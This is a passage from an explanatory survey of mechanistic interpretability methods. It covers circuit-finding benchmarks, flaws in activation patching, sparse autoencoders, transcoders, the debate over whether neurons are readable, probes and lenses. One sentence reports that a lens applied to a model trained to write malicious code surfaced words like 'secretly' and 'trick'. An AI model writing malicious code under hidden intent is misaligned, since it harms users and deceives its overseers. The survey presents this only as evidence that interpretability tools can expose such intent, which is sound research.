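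The network may represent the carry as a direction in the activations that involves many neurons, rather than in particular neurons. To allow for this, a method called distributed alignment search trains a rotation of the activations to find the best match. Training makes the test easier to pass, and if the matching function is flexible enough, any network can be matched to any algorithm.

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing, a way to test a whole explanation at once. An explanation implies that some differences between inputs should not matter to some components. Causal scrubbing replaces activations throughout the network with activations from other inputs that, according to the explanation, are equivalent at that point. If the model's performance drops, the explanation leaves out something the model uses. The full procedure treats every path from input to output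 separately. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the procedure impractical.

Wang and colleagues ran a small test with the same logic. They believed that the heads that detect the repeated name pass on its position, not the name itself. If so, replacing these heads' outputs with those from a sentence that repeats a different name in the same place should do no harm. The resulting change was less than 8% of the drop they got from patching the four heads that steer the name movers. Using outputs from sentences with different position information caused at least 88% of that drop.

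### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

There were many methods, and each paper tested its own on different tasks, so it was hard to tell which ones worked. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare them on the same models, inputs and measures. It covers the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four language models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters.

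One half of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Each method must produce circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, so that a convenient choice of size can't improve its result. The benchmark measures how far the circuit score at each size is from 1 and averages these distances, so a perfect result is 0. The table gives some of the results.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
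|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. Information flow routes, a method that makes no interventions and keeps an edge if what one component writes resembles what the next one reads, usually did better than chance but much worse than the gradient methods. Surprisingly, real patching sometimes did much worse than the gradient methods that approximate it. This may be partly because it was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It also tests edges one at a time, and removing a thousand edges together may have a very different effect from the sum of their separate effects. But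 the gradient methods share this weakness, so it can't explain the whole gap.

Methods that searched with counterfactual activations did better than those that searched with average activations, but the benchmark also uses counterfactual activations to score circuits. Its rankings therefore show which methods best predict the result of that one kind of intervention.

The other half of the benchmark uses interchange interventions to compare ways of locating a variable. Distributed alignment search did best, as expected, because it is the only method that trains its features on the algorithm being tested. In the multiple-choice task, it located the position of the right answer with 91% to 100% agreement in the best layer of each of three models. Features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features, did no better than ordinary neurons.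 No method convincingly located the carry in addition. Agreement reached at most 65% in Llama-3.1 8B and was no better than chance in Gemma-2 2B. Either these models don't add by carrying, or they store the carry in a form that the methods cannot detect.

Teams in a follow-up competition made modest improvements in finding circuits. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that it helped to average several methods' estimates, and to drop edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. On the multiple-choice task in Qwen-2.5, averaging improved the best score from 0.05 to 0.04 (lower is better). The entry that dropped edges was among the best on most tasks, but on multiple choice in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, worse than the 0.09 of plain edge attribution patching.

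### Parts in a setting they never meet

All of these tests share a weakness. To see what a circuit does on its own, the researcher has to replace the signals that normally surround it. The remaining parts then receive combinations of inputs that never occur in the intact model, so they may behave differently than they normally do.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that it is hard to avoid creating unnatural activations when intervening on a network. Suppose a pair of neurons only produces values on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's from the second gives (1, 1), a combination the pair never produces naturally because it is about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and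 colleagues prove that the same can happen with almost any shape, and they found unnatural activations with all three common methods they examined, including distributed alignment search.

Patched activations far from their usual range do no harm if the later layers ignore the difference. They can mislead when they switch on a normally inactive pathway that happens to produce the answer the explanation predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that one group has demonstrated this with patching, while another disputes how often it happens in practice. The software *reward-lens* (2026) flags these out-of-range activations and treats them as suspect if they also have a large effect. But an important component also has a large effect, so a flagged result needs another look but isn't necessarily wrong.

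Miller and colleagues showed how much the details of the replacement can matter. They retested the indirect-object circuit, varying whether they replaced whole components or single edges, whether they used averages or activations from one other sentence, and whether they treated token positions separately. The original score was 87%, but other reasonable choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median well over 100%. The score also varied widely between sentences, so even when the average was good, the circuit did not behave like the model on many of them.

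Some of this variation has a harmless explanation. Miller and colleagues demonstrate it with a tiny transformer whose weights are known to implement a particular program. The only useful information that one of its edges carries is the positions of the tokens. Replacing the edge's values with zeros destroys that information and breaks the program, so the edge seems to belong to the circuit. But the positions are the same in every input, so replacing the values with those from another input changes nothing, and the edge seems irrelevant. Three search algorithms had appeared to make mistakes on this network, but all three were perfect when each was judged against the circuit for the type of replacement it used.

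The choice of replacement therefore partly determines what the experiment tests. In the indirect-object task, zeros also remove the information that a name should come next, while averages over similar sentences keep it and test only how the model picks the name. In the invented example above, 0.85 and 0.5 could both be correct because they measure different things. Finding a circuit that doesn't depend on this choice requires a stricter test. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes accepting a circuit only with a proof that it works for every replacement value in a continuous range, which is similar to the idea behind the worst-case search that Bushnaq and colleagues use when they split up weights.

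### When the worse circuit gets the better score

An imperfect score might still be good enough for choosing between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), using pairs of circuits of the same size. They scored each circuit by how close its output probabilities came to the intact model's on 100 prompts, then measured how often it gave the same answer as the model on another 100. For the task of continuing a range of years, they counted valid answers instead. They called a pair "misranked" if the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts.

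They first made circuits without a search algorithm, by swapping parts of published ones at random. On four tasks in ordinary trained language models, the score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts. They then ran four search methods 30 times each on every task and compared the circuits each method produced. The last method in the table, Edge-SP, trains a mask that switches edges on and off.

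| Search method | Misranked pairs, values from other prompts | Average loss in those pairs | Misranked pairs, zeros | Average loss in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| The same with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

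The "loss" is how many percentage points worse the higher-scoring circuit did on the new prompts. It was small when the replacement values came from other prompts. Each circuit answered 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so one point is about three of its 300 answers, and some of these reversals may be noise. Using zeros as replacement values is clearly worse, and for some tasks it makes the score nearly worthless. On the year task, the score computed with zeros misranked 53% of the pairs of randomly altered circuits, with an average loss of about 26 points.

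Geng and colleagues blame the unnatural setting. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the wrong ranking had held up on both sets of prompts and the loss was at least half a point. In both circuits of each pair, they restored some of the replaced connections to their values in the intact model, without changing the circuits themselves. This corrected the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically 17 connections, was enough. The corrected pairs included 49 of the 50 in which the replacement values came from real prompts, so even such values can evidently disturb a circuit that is processing a different prompt.

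Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 random restorations for each pair and counted the pair as corrected if any one of them worked on both sets of prompts. The 96% therefore means that a suitable restoration nearly always exists, not that a typical one works. They acknowledge that the restored values may also give a circuit information it could not have computed itself. Their measure of behaviour is itself an intervention, because it counts how often a circuit gives the model's answers while everything else is replaced. A circuit that does well on it could still be using a different mechanism from the model's. One published circuit, for completing Python documentation, gave the model's answer only 34% of the time by this measure, and three of the four search methods did better on average. Syed and colleagues had used the same circuit as a correct answer when they compared search methods.

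### The case for intervening anyway

These results are a good reason not to trust a single circuit score, especially one based on zeros, but a weaker reason to give up interventions, because the alternative is to rely on observation. Someone who only watches the activations may find that they can tell from a head's output which name was repeated, but the network may never use that information. If changing the head's output changes the answer, that is evidence that the network does use it. Geng and colleagues themselves needed an intervention to find out why the score was failing.

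The objection is also weaker against some interventions than others. An unnatural activation could easily lower a logit difference, so a drop alone proves little. It is much less likely to turn 42 into 32, or to leave the answer unchanged when a researcher changes the repeated name but not its position. Grant and colleagues point out that finding unnatural activations doesn't by itself show that a method's conclusions are wrong. They also reduced the problem in a 7-billion-parameter language model, with no loss of accuracy, by adding a penalty for unnatural activations when training the alignment. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* objects that the penalty shrinks all unnatural activations, not just the harmful ones.

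A better safeguard is to use the explanation to predict something about the intact model. According to Wang and colleagues' circuit, GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, so repeating both names should confuse it. To test this, they added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part that the model had to complete. The model then favoured the wrong name 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time, so the added length was not the cause.

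Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The sentences also exposed a gap in the explanation. The heads that steer the name movers away from "John" also attended to the second "Mary". The original analysis had not covered this because none of its sentences repeated both names.

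## Rebuilding a network from readable parts

Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit shows how attention heads move a name to the end of a sentence, but it leaves the MLP blocks unexplained. To explain an MLP block, researchers have to divide it into smaller parts, most obviously its neurons. For several years, most researchers thought single neurons were too muddled to study, so they trained a second network to rewrite the activations in more readable units, called features. In 2025 a team at Anthropic used such features to replace every MLP block in a language model. In October 2026, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire argued that most neurons are readable after all.

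### Why one neuron responds to several things

The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network has to represent more properties than it has neurons, so it represents each property as a direction spread over many neurons, and these directions overlap.

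A layer with two neurons can represent three properties. For example, it can represent property A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows spaced at equal angles. To read a property, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that property's arrow, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right properties show up at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and all three readings are 0.

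Superposition therefore works only when few properties are present at once. This is usually the case in text, since a sentence about cats is rarely also about cars and tax law. A layer with thousands of neurons also has room for far more directions that barely overlap. But someone who watched only the first neuron in the example would see it change with A, B and C and find no common theme.

### Sparse autoencoders

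A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It converts a vector of activations x into a much longer list of feature values f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E is the encoder matrix, D is the decoder matrix, and b and c are vectors; training sets all four. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt vector x̂ is a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its value, plus the constant c. Training minimises

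loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises large feature values, which pushes most values to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, the autoencoder could copy x into the longer list, which would be no easier to read. Researchers usually fix the length of every column of D at 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the columns to compensate.

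Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of work on sparse coding and date its use on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. To label a feature, researchers look for what is common to the pieces of text that activate it most, either by reading the text themselves or by using another language model.

The penalty can also produce features that reflect the penalty more than the network. Suppose the network represents a poodle with two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "dog" and one for "curly". An autoencoder with a feature for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single "poodle" feature pointing halfway between them gives the same result with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The "dog" feature may then stay at zero for poodles, and anyone who uses it to find text about dogs will miss the text about poodles. Barez and colleagues list this problem, called feature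 absorption, among the method's known failures, along with duplicate features and "dead" features that never activate.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not the step that produced them. A transcoder has the same design, but it is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the block.

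This makes it easier to work out how features affect each other. With an autoencoder on each side of an MLP block, one feature affects another through the block's nonlinear neurons, so the effect changes from input to input. A transcoder feature writes its direction d into the residual stream, and a feature in a later layer depends on the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector e. Leaving aside attention and the rescaling of vectors, the direct effect of the earlier feature on the later one is the earlier feature's value times e · d, and e · d is the same for every input.

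In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. For the third layer, the predicted output is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃f₁ + D₂₃f₂ + D₃₃f₃

where f₁ holds the values of the features that read from layer 1, and D₁₃ holds the directions they write to layer 3. Language models often build up one signal over several layers. Separate transcoders would need a copy of the same feature in each of these layers, whereas a cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature for all of them, which makes the resulting diagram much shorter.

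### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders to build a replacement model, a copy of a language model with all its MLP blocks swapped for features. The attention heads stayed as they were. To explain the model's answer to one prompt, they then did the following:

1. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded its attention weights, its rescaling factors and the output of every MLP block.
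2. They ran the replacement model with those attention weights and rescaling factors held fixed.
3. At every layer and token position, they added an error term equal to whatever the features had missed, so that the final output matched the original's exactly.
4. They calculated how much each active feature, input token and error term contributed to each later feature and to the output.
5. They removed the parts with little influence on the answer and drew the rest as an attribution graph.

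With the attention weights fixed, each contribution to a feature is a simple product, and the contributions sum to the feature's total input. If that input is 3.0, the graph might attribute 1.6 to one earlier feature, 0.9 to another and 0.5 to error terms.

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". If the graph is right, the model works out the state as a step towards the answer. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the Texas features in the original model and activating the California ones. The answer changed to "Sacramento", the particular wrong answer predicted by the explanation,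 as with the carry in the addition example.

A replacement model is an imitation. Anthropic's researchers trained its features to copy the outputs of the MLP blocks, much as a shadow model copies the outputs of a whole network. Unlike a shadow model, it is built with white-box access, and its features have to match the original at every layer. This rules out many of the ways a shadow model could get the same answers. A replacement model therefore lies between an explanation derived from the weights and one based only on outputs. As with a shadow model, agreement with the original does not prove that the two work in the same way.

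Without the error terms, and with attention free to respond to the changes, Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The exact match in step 3 is not evidence of quality, because the error terms would produce it however bad the features were. Error terms also have no labels, so when much of the influence on an answer comes from them, the graph shows that something is missing but not what it is. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the attention weights are fixed in advance, the graph also doesn't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another.

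The graphs therefore need checking on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues strengthened or suppressed features in that model and compared the effects on later features with the replacement model's predictions. The predictions were reasonably accurate over short distances, but errors built up over more layers.

Labels are another weak point, because two features that seem to fit the same label can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe two cross-layer features that were both active when a model had to name the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green and raised the probability of words for green. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "green" to "red", but suppressing the second had no effect. This is because they connect to different later features. The second feeds into features for the colour codes that web designers use, and suppressing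 it did change the answer when the question was about the code for green.

To see how often labels mislead, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one of the features changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ordering gives 0.5. Given only the texts that activate each feature most, it scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the later features each one connects to improved the score to 0.381, and adding the output words as well improved it to 0.355. The sample is small and deliberately hard, but the usual way of labelling a feature evidently captures little of what it does in such cases.

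### How much of the model is missing

Researchers commonly use two numbers to measure how well features reproduce a network. Unexplained variance compares the activations with their rebuilt versions:

unexplained variance = total of ‖x − x̂‖² / total of ‖x − average x‖²

A value of 0.1 means that the features miss a tenth of the variation in the activations. That may or may not matter, because the network could be making heavy use of the missing tenth. Loss recovered therefore measures the effect on the model's predictions. The researcher puts the rebuilt activations into the network and compares its loss with the original loss and with the loss when that part of the network is removed, usually by setting its activations to zero:

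loss recovered = (loss with part removed − loss with part rebuilt) / (loss with part removed − original loss)

Suppose the loss is 2.0 originally, 2.4 with the rebuilt part and 10.0 with the part removed. Loss recovered is then (10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0) = 7.6 / 8.0 = 0.95.

The score is high mainly because removing the part does so much damage, and it doesn't mean that only 5% of the model is missing. Removal raises the loss to 10.0, which is what a model would get by guessing evenly among 22,000 tokens. If the researcher instead replaced the activations with their average and got a loss of 4.0, the same features would score (4.0 − 2.4) / (4.0 − 2.0) = 0.80.

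The rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.4 is more informative. It means that the rebuilt model typically gives the correct next token about two-thirds of the probability that the original model gave it. Making up that difference by training takes much more computation, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. If ten times the computation lowered the loss by 0.2, a model trained with a hundredth of the original's computation would have a loss of 2.4.

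Real autoencoders have had losses of about this size. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model's residual stream typically made the language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Studying a circuit of features means doing this at several layers, which may reduce performance further. Bushnaq also warned that features could miss half or even nine-tenths of what a model represents while raising the loss by only a fraction of a unit. Leo Gao, who later led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, basically agreed and called the loss-recovered figures based on zeros misleadingly large. He wanted researchers to report the loss in terms of computation and to measure separately how well people can explain when each feature activates.

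### The right output by a different route

Even with better reconstruction, the features might not work the way the network does. Anthropic researchers showed this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025) with a small network that computes the absolute value of each input. A faithful transcoder would have two features per input, one for positive values and one for negative. But when the training data repeated one combination of inputs often enough, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised the combination and produced the whole output.

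The sparsity penalty explains why. If the right output is (1, 1, 1), three separate features incur a penalty of 3λ, while one memorised feature incurs √3λ, or about 1.73λ. Both reconstruct the output equally well, so training pushes the transcoder toward the memorised one. An attribution graph would then show the model looking up an answer that it actually calculates. Bushnaq and colleagues imagined the same danger, a lookup table, when they split up weights, but it is harder to catch here because a transcoder doesn't have to add up to the network's actual weights.

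Another reason for doubt is that the features depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting weights. With about 131,000 features for an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, only around 30% of the features were shared across seeds. This doesn't show that the remaining features are false, since a network may have more real features than one autoencoder has room for, and each run could find a different selection. But it does mean that a list of features is not a complete inventory of what the network represents, and that a feature's absence from the list is weak evidence that the network lacks it. (Autoencoders trained on random networks can also yield features that look meaningful.)

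### Benchmarks and practical tasks

If reconstruction is a poor guide, researchers need another way to tell good features from bad ones. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, which scores autoencoders on eight measures, including how well the features separate concepts, whether automatic descriptions fit them, and whether removing features removes knowledge. Across more than 200 autoencoders, they found that improving the usual measures, sparsity and reconstruction, did not reliably improve the others. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains small sets of features nested inside larger ones so that it keeps broad concepts alongside narrow ones. It was slightly worse than its rivals at reconstruction but considerably better at separating concepts, so a researcher who chose by loss recovered would have rejected it.

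In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a practical test of autoencoder features for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts missing from the training data. The team compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, which was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature was enough to detect harmful intent. Classifiers using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, although the team had hoped that readable features would generalise better. The team then gave autoencoders a lower priority.

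The result is a fair test of one claimed benefit of features, that they would be better inputs for classifiers. It is weaker evidence about whether they help a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for. A list of features may suggest a concept that nobody had thought to label, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of the concept from the start.

### Are neurons readable after all?

All this work assumes that the network's own neurons are too tangled to study. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that they are not. He helped develop the case for superposition while at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire. The essay received much attention, including praise from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*.

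Cammarata supports his case partly by reinterpreting the original evidence. Early researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks in general used superposition because they had too few neurons, neurons in the smallest versions should have combined unrelated things most often. Instead, they covered broader categories, so that a small network had one neuron for cars where a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

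Cammarata also reconsiders the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition, which he found with Chris Olah in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. He now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. He attributes another neuron's response to both cats and cars to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

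He thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing and then extends to related things. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these inputs were unrelated.

The other part of the case is about current language models. Cammarata recalls that in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of neuron "poles" (one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand 2% to 4%. A neuron with a different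 job for each sign can still count as clean.

Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how far down the list of weaker activations the researcher looks. This is a serious limitation because an inventive reader can find a link between many pairs of inputs. An explanation of why they belong together may be plausible without being faithful, so predictions are a better test.

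In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a short description of it. Another model then used the description to pick out passages that would activate the neuron, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This test is fairly easy because most random passages have nothing to do with the neuron's subject.

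A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation token by token. When Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's strong activations, putting the predicted values in their place repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They could also use a description to write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions, and that their descriptions are most accurate for strong activations.

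When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, the loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, it would rise by about 0.06. That is much less than the 0.4 in the example above, but at the same invented rate it would still correspond to about half the training computation. Working with neurons avoids reconstruction error only if the researcher keeps all of them, because dropping the weak ones to shorten the explanation introduces a similar error.

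The number of neurons that remain is also large. The 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept are 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, as inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Tigges and colleagues also left one always-active expert untouched. inneratom-ai applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models therefore look cleaner by share, even though a complete account of any one prediction is longer.

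In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are on unrelated topics, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent something related to the fact.

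Superposition may still exist elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream needs it more, because every layer shares the same limited vector, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. She points out that the weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer active pieces in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. With superposition, there should be more. If she is right, neurons may be good units for MLP blocks, while the vectors passed between layers still need some kind of decomposition.

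Critics mainly object that a network with readable neurons is still far from readable as a whole. According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says that it makes the underlying problems no easier. *Methodological disaster zone*, an earlier page by Potts, is also critical of the alternative, noting that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of detecting concepts and steering models. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, who led the study of the addition network and now works at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

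Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because Hilton is judging how much of a model's computation anyone can explain, while Cammarata is reporting the share of parts to which a researcher can give a short label. In the addition network, knowing that a neuron responds to certain sums would not have revealed the rotation method, which depends on how hundreds of neurons combine. Cammarata says that his finding is not a full solution and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

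His narrower claim, that researchers gave up on neurons too early, has better support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, with no extra training. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. That kind of classifier had also beaten DeepMind's autoencoder features.

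## Explanations of internal states in ordinary language

Researchers who study neurons or features have to put into words what each one does. Other methods try to get words from the activations more directly. The simplest multiply an activation vector by a matrix and list the words with the highest scores. The most elaborate train a second language model to describe the vector in whole sentences. Sentences are easier to read than lists of features, but a language model can write convincing sentences about almost anything. Researchers therefore need careful tests to tell whether a description is based on the network's activations, the text of the prompt or a guess.

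### Probes

A probe tests whether activations carry a particular piece of information. To find out whether a layer represents the past tense, a researcher collects activations from sentences labelled "past" or "not past" and trains a small classifier on them. A linear probe computes

probability of past tense = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector, training sets w and b, and σ turns any number into a probability. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences. Barez and colleagues date the heyday of this work to 2016–2019, when researchers probed for things like syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length.

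High accuracy can be misleading because the probe may have learned the task by itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. The researcher assigns each word a fixed random category and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot represent these categories, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's category. A probe's 97% score on parts of speech is weak evidence about the network if the probe also scores 92% on the random categories, but much stronger evidence if it scores only 70% on them. Even then, only an intervention can show that the network uses the information.

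### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist described in 2020, needs no labelled examples, unlike a probe. It takes the residual stream h at a middle layer and treats it as if it were the network's final vector:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

W is the matrix that normally converts the final vector into logits, and norm is the usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

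This works only if the middle layers represent words in the same way as the last one, and early layers generally don't. The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference. Anthropic researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, in this case showing how much each number in the final vector changes when a number in the middle layer changes slightly. The lens uses an average Jacobian for each layer:

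J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh))

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. For example, suppose a middle layer represents "Texas" as (1, 0), later layers turn this into (0, 1), and W takes the score for "Texas" from the second number. The logit lens applies W directly to (1, 0), which gives "Texas" a score of 0. The Jacobian lens first multiplies (1, 0) by J to get (0, 1), then applies W, which gives "Texas" a score of 1.

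The slopes for a single prompt would mix the activation's general tendency with its role in that prompt. Averaging across prompts keeps the general tendency, so the top words are those the activation would typically make the model more likely to produce, now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick".

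The researchers also suppressed the part of the activations that the lens reads. The model still wrote fluently but did poorly at more complex internal reasoning, which is evidence that the network uses this part. In a set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda reports replicating some of the findings on a model with public weights. However, the lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic version can only list concepts that correspond to a single token.

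In October 2026 Anthropic described a refinement, the J++ lens. In the original lens, very noisy slopes at some positions spoil the average. The new version groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and learns a weight for each group, mostly discarding the bad ones. It also computes the slopes with layer-wise relevance propagation, the heatmap method behind relevance patching, and filters out spurious words. Anthropic's researchers report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but they describe the work as preliminary.

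### Scoring a label by what it predicts

A lens lists words for one activation, while a label is supposed to describe everything a neuron or feature responds to. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated writing and testing labels for neurons in GPT-2. One language model received the texts that activated a neuron most and wrote a short label. A second model, the simulator, received only the label and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

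Suppose a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" in a six-word text and silent on the other three words. With the label "city names", the simulator predicts this perfectly and scores 1. With the label "capital cities", it misses "NYC" and scores 0.71. But on text where the only cities mentioned are capitals, both labels would score 1. As Šekrst and Geld note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Bills and colleagues acknowledged that the test can't distinguish a label that captures what a neuron does from one that captures something correlated with it. A label that scores well can therefore fail when the data change. Correlation also ignores scale, so predictions at half the real strength still score 1.

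### Training a model to answer questions about activations

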